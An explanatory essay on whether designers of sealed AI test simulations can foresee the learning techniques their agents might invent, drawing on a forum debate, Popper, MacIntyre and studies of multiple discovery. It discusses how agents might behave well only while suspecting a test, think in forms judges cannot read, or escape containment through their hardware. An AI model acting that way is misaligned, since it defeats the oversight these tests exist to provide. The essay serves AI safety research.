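# Foreseeing the machine learning techniques that AI agents discover inside sealed simulations

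## Sealed simulations and the dispute over what agents may invent in them

A sealed simulation is a simulated world whose agents receive no information about the real world beyond what the designers put in. The agents are AI systems that perceive the simulated world, learn from it and act in it, and the designers build and run the simulation and judge the agents. Some AI safety researchers want to use such worlds to test advanced agents. Before an agent gets access to the real world, it (or another agent of the same design) would live in a simulated one, where it can't hurt anyone, and the designers would watch what it does once it has power.

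The plan has a problem when agents can improve themselves. A capable enough agent might invent new machine learning techniques, which are methods that make a learning system more capable or reduce the compute needed to train or run it. A technique could be an optimizer (the rule by which training adjusts the numbers, or weights, inside a neural network), an architecture (the way the network's parts connect) or a training procedure. An agent that has improved itself this way may differ greatly from the agent that passed the test. The designers would therefore like to see the improvement happen inside the simulation, but it isn't obvious that they can, since they don't know what the agent would invent. Jacob Cannell, who had just published a detailed scheme for such tests, and Beren Millidge, a machine learning researcher, argued about this in September 2022.

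### Cannell's simbox

Cannell posted his scheme on the forum LessWrong under the title *LOVE in a simbox is all you need*, where LOVE stands for "Learning Other's Values or Empowerment". In arguing for simulation, he points out that carmakers test cars in simulation and governments simulate nuclear explosions instead of setting them off. He thinks artificial general intelligence, or AGI (a system with roughly the breadth of human intelligence), is probably far more dangerous than a nuclear weapon, so he considers it reckless to test it for the first time in the real world.

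A simbox, short for simulation sandbox, tests designs more than individual agents. Designers put a proposed architecture into an environment with a mix of other agents and see how capable and altruistic it is. Altruism here means acting for the values or the empowerment of others, and empowerment is roughly an agent's ability to steer its own future. Simboxes could range in complexity from a text adventure narrated by a language model, to a world like Minecraft, to photorealistic fantasy worlds with small societies in them. Cannell hopes that trends across many runs will let designers predict how a design will behave once they scale it up and release it.

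To score altruism, the designers steer agents into situations where one agent's interests conflict with those of the others. Panels of human judges watch from outside and rate what the agent does, and they can also read and search the agents' thoughts. Narrow AI systems learn to predict the ratings so that the method scales. The best candidates face a final test, in which the winning agent gains power over its whole world. It must then either give up its own life to revive and empower all the other agents, or keep the world for itself to their detriment. As a cross-check, the designers could run several worlds in parallel, take out copies of the other agents, and ask them which winner's world they would rather live in.

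In Cannell's proposal, the agents must not know that they are being tested in a simulation. An agent that suspects a test has a motive to behave well until it ends, so the judges learn little from its good behaviour. Cannell surveys the history of religion with this problem in mind. Agents who came to believe in a last judgement would have the same selfish motive, so he wants worlds whose belief systems have no such judgement, or have one that rewards something unrelated to altruism. The other reason is containment, since he concedes that a moderately superhuman agent could be hard to contain if it had digested much of the internet and knew it was in a simulation.

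Cannell's remedy for both is to keep the agents ignorant by raising them in low-tech worlds, historical or fantastic, that lack even the words for computation or simulation. He argues that raw intelligence would not make up for this. Einstein or von Neumann, raised in a village around 400 BCE, would have become a Pythagoras or a Plato at best, and more likely a farmer. In a footnote, he concedes that a superintelligence with vast computing power might infer the rough shape of the outer world from very little, but he expects that anyone running the simulation would notice a computation of that size.

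Leakage is information that passes through the seal in either direction. In Cannell's design, the agents never see the judges' ratings, so they cannot learn to please the judges. Agents generally begin and end their lives inside the simulation. Only "a few to zero bits", in practice its score, pass from a risky agent to another simulation or to the outside. An agent is let out whole only if its promise far outweighs its risk. The seal need not be perfect. As Cannell remarked to Millidge, a simulation built on no information from our world would not be a simulation. The aim is to filter out modern knowledge and anything else that does not fit the simulated world.

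One of the things Cannell wants to measure is a design's capacity for technological innovation, but his worlds have no technology, so he uses magic instead. A good magic system is a hard intellectual puzzle that agents have selfish reasons to solve. The designers can also compress a whole history of technology into it, with spells in place of nuclear weapons, nanotechnology and mind uploading.

The *Blog post review* (2022), on the weblog Bayesian Investor, found the post very interesting but regretted that its ideas on alignment (getting AI systems to act as people would want) come near the end of a long discussion of other topics. A reader who had also reviewed the post at length later commented under it that the simbox was a valuable guide to testing AIs safely, even if everything else in the post turned out to be wrong.

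### Millidge's dilemma and Cannell's replies

Millidge, who commented under the username beren, agreed with much of this. He too expected that if AI improves gradually, success would come from many rounds of automated testing in simulation. But he worried about rapid self-improvement, which forum writers call "foom", where AI systems improve AI systems so fast that each gain comes sooner than the last.

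A simbox can easily imitate most gains in power. If an agent learns a spell that levels castles, the simulator deletes a castle. Millidge asked what happens when the agent brews a potion that makes it twice as intelligent. The castle exists only in the simulation, but the agent's mind is a real network running on real hardware, so the designers would have to improve that network. They could give it more computing power, following the scaling laws that relate a network's performance to its size and training, but the first AGIs will almost certainly already use about as much hardware as anyone has. The alternative is a better algorithm, which is presumably where much of real self-improvement would come from. The designers have none to add, because they would have built any better algorithm they knew into the agent at the start.

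Algorithmic slack is the improvement still obtainable from better algorithms on the same hardware. Cannell disputed the premise that much of it would remain. In his view, brains already run something close to the best possible learning algorithms, so a system that matches them will have used up most of the slack. If much of it does remain, he answered, designers can build new algorithmic advances into new simboxes as they come along, or upgrade an agent mid-run, using the potion as a cover story. Agents that had proved themselves safe could also "graduate" from the simbox and work outside it as engineers on better AGI and better simboxes.

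Millidge did not see how the upgrade could work. If the agents do real machine learning research inside the simulation, their results carry over to our world only if their world closely resembles it, with learning systems that behave as ours do. The research would then teach the agents about our reality, which the seal is meant to prevent. If the designers instead replace the research with a magical substitute, such as brewing a potion, the agents learn nothing about our world but also produce no techniques. The designers must then supply the improvement themselves, and they may be unable to come up with the techniques that an agent would have invented.

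He wanted people to build simboxes, but he concluded that if there is enough slack for rapid self-improvement, simboxes will show very little of it. In that case, he argued, researchers should put more effort into objectives that provably stay safe across large jumps in capability, if such objectives exist, and into building agents that cannot or do not want to improve themselves so fast.

Cannell answered the dilemma by saying that no agent does machine learning research in a simbox. He had said only that agents, or rather architectures, that pass the test can graduate and help with research outside.

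This keeps the simulation sealed and gives up on observing self-improvement inside it. The choice is coherent, but it means that a simbox score describes an agent as it was before any such improvement. Graduation has a similar drawback. The agent's inventions are now real, and the designers are relying on a judgment they made when it knew nothing of our world.

Upgrading an agent mid-run is more useful than Millidge allowed. Designers could hold back a technique they already have, let an agent grow up without it, and install it when the agent drinks the potion. They would then see how that design handles a sudden jump in its own ability. But the jump could only reach the present frontier, and Millidge was asking about what lies beyond it.

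The dilemma matters much less if there is little slack, because little is left to invent. Cannell thought the history of deep learning suggested this was the case. Millidge also found foom very unlikely under current scaling laws, but he did not think the evidence ruled out a radically better kind of system that neither evolution nor engineers had yet found. Much depends on whether the returns to research, r, are above 1, because self-improvement then accelerates. Here r is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles.

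The two also disagreed about how much extra computation sealing a simulation would require. Millidge pointed out that current systems train quickly because civilisation has already produced their data. A sealed world cannot use data from the internet, which is full of information about humans, machine learning and simulations. The designers would have to re-create the process that generated the data, which he thought closer to simulating a civilisation than a single agent. Cannell estimated that each agent would need about 20 years of experience, which many copies learning in parallel could compress about a hundredfold. He reckoned that if developing AGI takes N training runs, developers can do them all in simboxes and add a single run outside. He estimated that the extra run would take 10^25 operations or fewer (10^16 per second for a brain-sized model, over the 10^9 seconds of a 30-year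 upbringing) and cost less than $10 million on 2022 hardware.

He cited VPT, a system that reached expert level in Minecraft after the equivalent of ten years of human play, as evidence that agents can learn from so little experience. The example is awkward because VPT learned largely from recordings of human players, and a strict seal would have to restrict such outside data.

This dispute over data also determines which agents can be tested. Cannell asked Millidge to set aside large language models and consider agents that learn everything in simulated worlds. A language model has already been trained on much of the internet, including machine learning papers, and sealing the simulation does not remove what it learned from them.

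### Three levels of foresight

Millidge's objection depends on what designers cannot know, but people can know more or less about a technique that nobody has found yet. One example is a technique that doubles training efficiency. Simon Willison, a software developer, quotes an explanation of such gains, called "compute multipliers", on his weblog. With a fourfold multiplier, a model that used to need 100 units of computing power needs 25, or the same 100 units can train a model that would once have needed 400. For a doubling, the figures are 50 and 200.

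A forecast of effect gives the size of the gain: training efficiency will double. A forecast of kind gives the family of technique behind it, in this case a better optimizer. A forecast of method gives the technique itself, down to the update rule. The standard rule, gradient descent, changes a weight w by subtraction,

w ← w − ηg,

where g is the slope of the error with respect to w, and η sets the size of the step. A forecast of method might hold that the doubling will come from multiplying instead, so that for a positive weight

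w ← w · exp(−ηg).

Multiplicative rules of this sort already exist. Cannell told Millidge that they might be better than the standard rule in the long run if the circuits a network has to learn follow a log-normal distribution rather than a normal one. An agent that found such a rule would therefore be rediscovering it, meaning that it arrived at a technique people already knew but had not given it. Millidge's objection does not apply to rediscoveries, because the designers already know the technique and can install it.

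How much the designers must foresee to imitate the potion depends on their hardware. If they have hardware to spare, they only need to predict a technique's effect, which they can imitate, at least crudely, by enlarging the agent until it is twice as capable, ignoring how a real agent would have managed it. Predicting the kind of technique would help the judges, who could search the agents' thoughts for work on, say, optimizers. Without spare hardware, the designers must predict the method itself, because somebody has to write it into the network. It is an open question whether anyone can predict a method without inventing it.

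Knowing a method does not guarantee being able to predict how well it will work, either. *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* recounts that many ideas for architectures and learning algorithms lay unexplored until graphics processors made it affordable to try them at scale. Before then, nobody had been able to measure how much those ideas would help.

### Where a technique can appear

A technique can appear in what an agent knows. For example, a philosopher in a simulated village might work out on paper how a mind should revise its habits after a mistake, and his rule might happen to amount to a better optimizer. He gains little from it because he can't access the weights of the network that runs him. The idea can still leave the simulation because the judges read the agents' thoughts, and a judge who understands the rule learns something that isn't in any score.

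A discovery can also appear in code the agent writes. This requires a computer or another tool that runs programs, which Cannell's low-tech worlds lack. Research agents work this way, using a language model with tools to propose, code and test changes to machine learning systems. Code is the easiest form of discovery to examine because designers can keep it, read it, rerun it and measure the gain. It can also improve another system, such as a successor, without changing the agent that wrote it.

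The technique can also appear in the learning procedure that the agent's network learns to carry out. Training adjusts the network by a rule that the designers wrote, but the trained network may then learn from its surroundings by a different rule that nobody wrote and that exists only as a pattern in the weights. Cannell's account of the brain gives reason to expect this. He describes the brain as searching over architectures while it learns, so that modules which normally process vision can organise themselves for echolocation when visual input is missing, and he expects AGI to be similar. He also likens the attention mechanism of transformers, the architecture behind current language models, to synapses that change quickly while the network is running.

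An agent in a simbox could acquire a better learning procedure in this way without a computer and without knowing it had done so. Cannell's assurance that no agent does machine learning research inside covers deliberate work on theory and code, but not an agent that acquires the procedure just by growing up. The judges would get little help from reading the agent's thoughts, which need not mention the procedure, and would have to find it in the network itself.

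## Arguments of principle about predicting inventions

Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, argued in 1957 that nobody can predict an invention without making it, and the moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre gave the argument a more memorable form in 1981. Both were attacking the idea that social scientists could predict human affairs the way astronomers predict eclipses. A later argument from AI safety is that people cannot predict exactly what something smarter than they are will do. All three are serious arguments against forecasting the method itself, but they establish much less about forecasting its effect or its kind.

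### Popper on future knowledge

Popper's target was historicism, by which he meant the belief that history follows laws that let us predict its course. Marxism was a leading example. In the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* he set out his refutation in five steps, roughly as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge has a strong influence on history.
2. We have no rational or scientific way to predict how our scientific knowledge will grow.
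3. So we cannot predict the course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history that predicts events as theoretical physics does.
5. So historicism fails, because it aims at such a theory.

McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, illustrates the first three steps with Thomas Malthus, who predicted that population growth and limited resources would cause mass starvation. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about producing food and controlling population, and his prediction failed.

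The argument depends mostly on step 2. Popper found this step convincing in itself, because if knowledge grows at all, "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". *Can we predict the future course of history?*, a blog post about the preface, gives the internet as an example. If someone in 1957 had had a clear idea of the internet and how it would work, that idea would have been part of the knowledge of 1957. Popper admitted that his reasoning was not a proof, but said he had proved elsewhere that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

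The contradiction arises only if the forecast contains the knowledge it forecasts. Suppose designers predict that their agents will find an update rule that doubles training efficiency. The prediction does not contain the rule, and the designers could have good evidence for the prediction before anyone has found the rule. The same goes for a prediction that the technique will be an optimizer. Popper's reasoning therefore supports step 2 for forecasts of method, but step 3 requires step 2 to hold for forecasts of effect, because history depends on what inventions do. Popper allowed conditional predictions, such as an economic theory's claim that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. He claimed to rule out predictions of history only to the extent that new knowledge influences history, but the contradiction does not support even that claim.

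McDonough finds step 1 ambiguous because it mentions human knowledge without specifying which kind, while step 2 is about scientific knowledge. The difference matters for simulated agents because an agent may become more capable through a learning procedure that exists only in its weights and that nobody has ever stated. Designers may well fail to foresee such a procedure, but an argument about the growth of science doesn't show that they must fail to.

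Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* attacks step 2 more directly. It objects that Popper defines future knowledge as knowledge we don't have now, so it follows trivially that we have none of it now. The definition doesn't show that there will be any such knowledge, or that we can't predict what people will come to accept. The article compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they won't know some of the answers in an exam, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. The professor's reason is true, but it doesn't show that the exam contains any such questions. The article also mentions a milder objection, that people at the start of the twentieth century foresaw television without knowing how to make a set, which means they forecast the effect, and perhaps the kind, but not the method.

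The exam objection works against Popper because he claimed to have logic on his side. It gives designers little reassurance, though, since even its author would bet that things we don't know now will influence history. Whether the agents will discover techniques that the designers don't already know depends on how much algorithmic slack remains, which logic cannot settle.

Malthus's failed forecast should also make designers cautious. It was a forecast of effect, which no contradiction ruled out, but it relied on a trend, and Popper thought it a mistake to confuse trends with laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that a law holds universally, whereas a trend can change or reverse when the conditions behind it change. Designers who extend past gains in training efficiency also rely on a trend, and a new technique could change the conditions behind it.

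In some respects, though, a sealed simulation is easier to predict than human history. Popper thought that science could make long-term unconditional predictions only about systems that are well isolated, stationary and recurrent, like the solar system. The seal isolates the simulated world, and the designers can make it recur by restarting it, but it isn't stationary, because its agents learn. Popper's proof concerns predicting one's own results, whereas the designers are outside the simulation and predict the agents' results. Their forecasts also don't affect what happens inside, because the agents never read them. By contrast, McDonough points out that Marx's published predictions showed capitalists how to prevent the revolution.

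### MacIntyre's wheel

In chapter 8 of *After Virtue*, MacIntyre tells a story set in the Stone Age. Someone predicts that within ten years a person will invent the wheel. A companion asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes the rim, the spokes and the hub, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just done it. The argument can be put in three premises and a conclusion:

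1. To predict an invention in full, the forecaster must say what it is.
2. To say for the first time what it is, is to invent it.
3. Nobody can later invent what someone has already invented.
4. So nobody can predict in full an invention that is still to come.

The conclusion applies only to complete predictions. Without inventing anything, the forecaster could have predicted the wheel's effect, that one person would soon move a load that then took four, or its kind, that the new device would roll. Saying that the device would roll comes close to describing the method. A modern optimizer's success may depend on many details, so predicting its kind reveals less about its method.

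The second premise is also too strong. *Strong uncontainability*, a LessWrong page about agents whose plans we could not recognise as good in advance, gives the example of someone in the tenth century who happens to think of the exact blueprint of an air conditioner. That person would not expect it to cool a house, because they don't know how pressure relates to temperature or how electricity can power a compressor. They have described the air conditioner without inventing it in any useful sense.

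In machine learning, a program could easily do this on purpose by printing every update rule that fits on one line, and the list might include the rule that an agent will discover next year. But the list is useless as a forecast until somebody knows which rule works, and finding that out is a large part of the research. This supports a weaker version of MacIntyre's conclusion, that nobody can single out a technique and know that it works without doing much of the inventor's work.

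The third premise fails in a sealed world. If the forecaster keeps quiet, people across the mountains who have never heard of him can still invent the wheel, and he can predict that they will. Similarly, a simulation's designers already know gradient descent, so they can predict that simulated agents will discover it, although the reliability of that prediction depends on how often independent researchers make the same discovery. Full forecasts are therefore possible for rediscoveries, but not for the techniques that worried Millidge, which nobody outside the simulation has found.

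### Agents smarter than their designers

Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments would apply even if the agents were no cleverer than the designers. The argument from superior intelligence goes back to the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge. *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on the online reference work Arbital, quotes his account of trying to write a story about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected it, writing "you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first AI alignment researchers, wrote much of Arbital's material on alignment.

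Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states that in domains too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The standard example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as it did by making those moves. To build a program that played better than they did, the programmers therefore had to give up predicting its moves. They still knew it would try to win, and the stronger they made it, the more confident they could be that it would succeed.

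Arbital compares Deep Blue with an imaginary player called RandomBlue. Before each of Deep Blue's moves, a human opponent writes down a probability for every legal move. If there are 20 and the opponent has no idea, each gets 5%. RandomBlue picks its move at random using those same probabilities. The opponent is therefore equally uncertain about the next move of either player, but expects a much harder game against Deep Blue. A surprising move also means something different in each case. Deep Blue plays a move z only if

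EU[z] > EU[y] for every other legal move y,

where EU[y] is its estimate of the chance of winning after y. If it plays a move that the opponent thought unlikely, the move is probably better than the opponent realised. An unlikely move from RandomBlue is probably just a bad one.

When an agent pursues a strange line of research, judges can use the agent's record to forecast the effect of the research without understanding it. If the agent has often succeeded where they expected it to fail, the strangeness suggests a larger gain than they had forecast. Without such a record, the agent may be wasting its time.

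In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) turns Vinge's principle into a proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, that person could make the same decisions and would therefore be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can accurately predict its decisions.

It is doubtful that anyone who can predict an agent's decisions must be as smart as that agent. *More on predicting agents*, a forum discussion, gives the example of Alice, who favours teamwork, and Bob, who favours independence. Each can predict what the other will do but believes their own way is better, so one of them sticks with a worse strategy while knowing the better one. People can also predict with machine help, which Arbital's claim excludes. A commenter there observes that someone could in principle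 work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper and obtain every move. This would take far too long to be practical, so the principle is partly about speed.

Yampolskiy's claim is narrower than his title suggests. He says that nobody can predict specific actions precisely and consistently, but he allows that statistical predictions can do better than chance. He also cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change step by step according to simple rules. Some of these systems are computationally irreducible, meaning that there is no shortcut to computing their exact future state. Yet Israeli and Goldenfeld could predict the large-scale behaviour of such systems using simpler automata that ignored the details. Perhaps an agent's overall capability is similarly predictable even though its techniques are not, but this is only an analogy.

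The proof doesn't establish Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible. A chess program that correctly checks each move against the rules will never play an illegal one, even if its programmers can't predict which legal move it will choose.

An agent can surprise its designers without being smarter than they are. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, calls an agent cognitively uncontainable when we cannot hold all of its possible strategies in our minds. Superior intelligence is the usual reason, but a less capable agent can be uncontainable if it searches a part of a rich domain that people find hard to search. This second case is relevant to sealed simulations, where agents start without human methods and so have less reason to search where people have.

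Yudkowsky contrasts rich domains with tic-tac-toe, which people can play perfectly, so that even the most intelligent opponent can only draw. If Cannell is right that brains already run something close to the best learning algorithm, then learning, like tic-tac-toe, has a limit, and brains are already near it. But that limit applies only to how well an algorithm can learn, so designers could know that nothing learns much better than a brain and still not know how a brain does it.

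### When knowing the effect is enough

A spectator who has bet on Deep Blue only needs to know who will win. Designers are sometimes in a similar position. If they are deciding how strong the containment should be, or at what level of capability to stop a run, they can work from a forecast of the techniques' effects. Chess makes this look easier than it usually is, because only the result of a game matters.

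In other cases, what happens along the way matters too. *What is Vingean uncertainty?*, an introduction to the idea, warns that we could predict that a superintelligence will achieve its goals without being able to predict the harmful side effects of its actions. Techniques can have side effects as well. Suppose two techniques each double training efficiency. One is a better optimizer, and the agent goes on thinking in words that the judges can read. The other makes the agent think in long strings of numbers, which the judges can't follow. A forecast of kind might have warned them of this, but a forecast of effect could not, because both techniques produce the same gain in capability.

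Deep Blue's programmers also knew its goal, because they had written the criterion by which it chose its moves and it did not change that criterion during a game. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, whom Yampolskiy quotes, suggest that we may be able to predict the consequences of running a smarter agent by inspecting its design. Arbital applies this idea to agents that build successors or modify their own code. Whoever approves the new design must decide without knowing exactly what the new agent will perceive, think or do.

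But the person approving a design can at least inspect it. If an agent invents a technique and applies it to itself, nobody outside the simulation has inspected the resulting design. The technique might change what the agent wants as well as how capable it is. In that case the designers would not know what it was trying to achieve, so they could not predict the outcome from its competence the way Deep Blue's programmers did.

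### Chosen physics and fixed mathematics

Designers have a great advantage over the tenth-century observer because they choose the laws of the simulated world. *Strong uncontainability* argues that knowledge of a domain can give us reason to think that even a very smart agent has limits there. For example, we know enough chemistry to doubt that any agent could turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents. Yampolskiy quotes Michael Nielsen's similar point that the laws of physics let us exclude some possibilities for the future after advanced AI. This reasoning is stronger inside a simulation. If nothing burns there, no agent will make gunpowder. The designers can read and change all the rules, though they may overlook a bug or an odd combination of rules.

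This limits only what agents can build inside the simulated world, because the agents run on real hardware. Yudkowsky imagines a tic-tac-toe program that uses its transistors as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent.

Unlike gunpowder, a learning algorithm doesn't depend on a world's physics or chemistry to work well. If the multiplicative update rule and ordinary gradient descent start from the same point on the same data, which one reaches a given error in fewer steps is a mathematical fact, so it is the same in every world where someone can carry out the computation. A simulation's designers can choose a physics without explosives, but they can't change the mathematics that makes some learning algorithms good. If a simulated scholar finds a good algorithm, it will therefore work the same way in our world.

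The designers keep some influence, because the best rule depends on the data, and they choose the data when they choose the world. Cannell's remark about multiplicative rules depended on the distribution of circuits that a network has to learn. In a world with a different distribution, agents might have little use for such a rule. A proof about an algorithm carries over from any world, but a technique's performance in practice carries over only from a world that closely resembles ours. Millidge thought this limit applied to research results in general. Designers could make the learning problems unlike ours to keep useful techniques from turning up, but they would then find out less about how the agents would learn in our world.

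It matters less that the mathematics is the same if agents have no computers, because they cannot run experiments or alter their own code. But some techniques can be invented with pen and paper. Augustin-Louis Cauchy described gradient descent in 1847 as a way of solving systems of equations, though he could not have tested it on a network with billions of weights. The lack of computers therefore does more to stop agents from finding out which techniques work than from thinking of them. Learning procedures can also arise in an agent's weights during training, and the lack of computers does nothing to prevent this.

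The reply therefore works fairly well in the case of deliberate research. Designers who rely on it can predict that their agents will find few tested techniques, because the designers have withheld the means of testing. The prediction stops applying once an agent moves to a world that has computers.

### Looking instead of predicting

One general way round all these arguments is to run the simulation and see what happens. Yampolskiy cites two ideas from the theory of computation that seem to favour this approach. Stephen Wolfram's principle of computational irreducibility holds that some complex behaviour can be predicted only by running the program. Rice's theorem states that no general method can decide, for every program, whether it has a given non-trivial behaviour. Designers may still be able to decide this for their particular program, and if they can't, they can run it and observe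 what it does until they stop it.

Running the simulation also avoids Popper's contradiction, in which a forecaster must already have knowledge that will only be discovered later. Designers only need to know about a technique before they release their agents, and by then the agents have already discovered it. Arbital's commenter, working through Deep Blue's calculations on paper, would also learn the result by running the process, but very slowly.

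Designers who do this have replaced foresight with observation. They have seen one run, and how well it predicts another is a statistical question. The agents must also be able to make discoveries. Without computers they will have few tested techniques, but giving them computers and realistic learning problems brings back the leakage that Millidge worried about.

The designers must also recognise the techniques that agents discover. A person in the tenth century who could not understand the blueprint of an air conditioner could still feel the cold air from a working one. Similarly, designers can rerun code and measure the gain to tell that a technique works without understanding why. It is harder to measure what else the technique does, and they cannot test a technique they have not noticed, such as a learning procedure in an agent's weights.

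*Strong uncontainability* also raises the possibility of a superintelligence using methods that nobody could explain to us, even after we had seen them work. A chimpanzee that encountered an air conditioner, for example, might notice that the room was cooler, but it would not know to check for a refrigerant leak.

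## Studies of how far research can be forecast

Popper's and MacIntyre's arguments do not rule out forecasting a discovery's effect or its kind, or predicting rediscoveries. Whether anyone can make such forecasts well is an empirical question. Sociologists have studied it by counting how often people make the same discovery independently. More recently, computer scientists have compared predictions about machine learning research with what happened next.

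### Discoveries made more than once

In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place. They also thought inventions could not be known in advance, according to AcaWiki's summary of their article, *Are Inventions Inevitable?* The two claims are compatible, because the right conditions might guarantee that somebody will find a thing even if nobody can predict what it will be.

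The sociologist Robert Merton called such discoveries "multiples". *Classics in Historiography of Science*, a blog post about him, quotes his 1961 hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples". In his view, the discoveries that need a special explanation are those made only once. Henry Cavendish, for example, kept many of his results to himself, and other people later found them again. Merton thought that a genius does the work of many lesser scientists, who would eventually have made the same discoveries without him.

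If Merton was right that discoveries are inevitable, designers could predict that their agents will sooner or later rediscover most of what people know. But in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody had properly identified. Historians know who solved a problem, but they usually don't know how many others tried and failed, so they can't say how many scientists, of what ability, must work on a problem before a solution becomes likely within a given time. Designers would need to know this to predict when their agents will rediscover something.

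Backpropagation is the best-known multiple in machine learning. It is a way of calculating the slopes that gradient descent needs, one for every weight in a network. With a million weights, one could nudge each weight in turn and rerun the network to see how the error changes, but this takes a million extra runs. Backpropagation gets all the slopes from one pass forward through the network and one pass back. Suppose a weight w affects a value h inside the network, h affects the output y, and y affects the error E. By the chain rule of calculus,

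dE/dw = dE/dy · dy/dh · dh/dw.

All the weights that feed into h share the first two factors, so the procedure calculates those once and reuses them as it works back from the error.

Henry Kelley and Arthur Bryson worked out an early form of backpropagation around 1960 to optimise flight paths. Seppo Linnainmaa published a general version for computer programs in 1970 to track rounding errors. Paul Werbos described the method in his 1974 doctoral thesis and later applied it to neural networks. David Parker and Yann LeCun each arrived at it in the mid-1980s, and David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it famous in 1986.

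This history fits Ogburn and Thomas's view, since anyone who knew the chain rule and needed the slopes of a long calculation already had most of the method. It gives less reason to think that people can forecast what a method will achieve. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert guessed that extending simple networks to many layers would be unproductive, although control engineers already had the method that would later train such multilayer networks.

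Designers could reasonably expect agents who have calculus, computers and layered networks to find backpropagation. Agents in Cannell's low-tech villages have none of these, so the repeated discovery of backpropagation in our world is little evidence of what they would do.

### How chance produces multiples

Multiples would occur even if discovery were mostly luck. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined a thousand blindfolded people who each reach for one of a thousand apples on a tree. Several hands land on some apples, and none on others. If people reach for ideas independently and at random, and m is the average number who reach each one, the Poisson distribution gives the share of ideas that exactly k people find:

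P(k) = e^(−m) · m^k / k!

With m = 1, P(0) and P(1) both equal e^(−1), or 37%. So 37% of the available ideas are never found, another 37% are each found by one person, and the remaining 26% are each found by two or more. Historians see only the ideas that someone found, and 42% of those would be multiples. They might conclude that discovery is inevitable, even though more than a third of the available ideas were never found. The table shows how the shares change with m.

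| Average discoverers per idea (m) | Missed | Found once | Found more than once | Multiples among found ideas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 94% | 6% | 0.2% | 3% |
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton also treats chance as the primary cause of scientific creativity. In his theory, logic, genius and the spirit of the times matter mainly because they help or constrain a process of chance combination. The Poisson model could represent them as influences that raise or lower m.

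We can't estimate m from a list of multiples, because the people who compile such lists don't survey all ideas. *How common is independent discovery?*, by the economist Matt Clancy, reviews studies that counted more systematically. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that someone had already beaten them to their current project. If they were on average halfway through, the chance over a whole project was about 2.5%. In structural biology, where researchers deposit their models of proteins in a shared database before publication, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer. Patent disputes suggest a much lower rate of about 0.02%.

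A 3% rate of multiples corresponds to an m of about 0.06, which means that people miss 94% of the available ideas. They may still find these ideas later, since the studies count only discoveries made at around the same time. Clancy estimates that an idea with a steady 2–3% chance of being published each year has a 54–67% chance of remaining unpublished after twenty years. At 10% per year, that chance falls to 12%.

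The higher figure may be more realistic for ideas that look important beforehand, because more people work on them. In the protein data, the most popular group of related proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Clancy concludes that we would probably rediscover the core of our knowledge if we lost it, but that many peripheral discoveries would stay lost. He thinks the discoveries least likely to be made again are those whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Machine learning seems to have some of these, such as layered networks, which Minsky and Papert dismissed.

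The same model gives a rough estimate of the share of the agents' discoveries that would be new to their designers. If people and agents independently search the same stock of ideas, the chance that people have missed any given idea the agents find is e^(−m), where m describes the human effort. If m is 1, 37% of the agents' discoveries are new to us, and if m is 3, 5% are. These figures are only illustrations, because nobody knows m for machine learning techniques and the agents might search a different stock.

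Clancy also describes what happened when politics cut scientists off from one another. During the First World War, the share of citations going to papers from the enemy side fell by 85%, and the topics of the two sides' papers drifted further apart each year. During the Cold War, Soviet mathematicians developed whole fields that Americans had barely studied. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck for 20 years on a problem of a kind that Soviet scientists had studied extensively.

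These communities shared a science before they separated. Agents in a sealed simulation would have much less in common with us, so designers should expect their work to differ from ours in the details at least as much. This is a reason to forecast the kinds of technique agents will discover rather than the specific methods, even when they work on the same problems as people.

### Which ideas researchers will combine

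The Science4Cast competition tested something close to a forecast of kind. In *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022) describe the competition's network, which they built from more than 100,000 research papers. Each of its more than 64,000 nodes represents a concept in AI research, and a line joins two concepts if they appear together in a paper.

*A Method to Predict Semantic Relations on Artificial Intelligence Papers* (2022) describes a competition to forecast new links in a network of AI concepts. Competitors received the network as it stood in 2017 and had to predict which unconnected pairs researchers would join by 2020. The network's 64,000 concepts form about two billion possible pairs. Competitors could train their systems on the changes from 2014 to 2017, for which they had the answers. Memorising the 2017 network was not enough, because the predictions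 concerned later years.

*Network-based link prediction of scientific concepts* (2022) describes one entry and mentions some standard methods for this kind of problem. The simplest counts common neighbours. If researchers have already combined two concepts with many of the same partners, but never with each other, the method predicts that researchers will soon combine the two. Krenn and colleagues were surprised to find that the best entries used carefully chosen features of the network rather than learning everything from the raw data. So fairly simple regularities in what researchers have combined help predict what they will combine next.

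Such predictions are useful but limited. A predicted line between "attention" and "image recognition" would show designers where to look, but not how to combine the two or whether the result would be any good. Some successful predictions may also be rather uninformative, because popular concepts gain new connections all the time.

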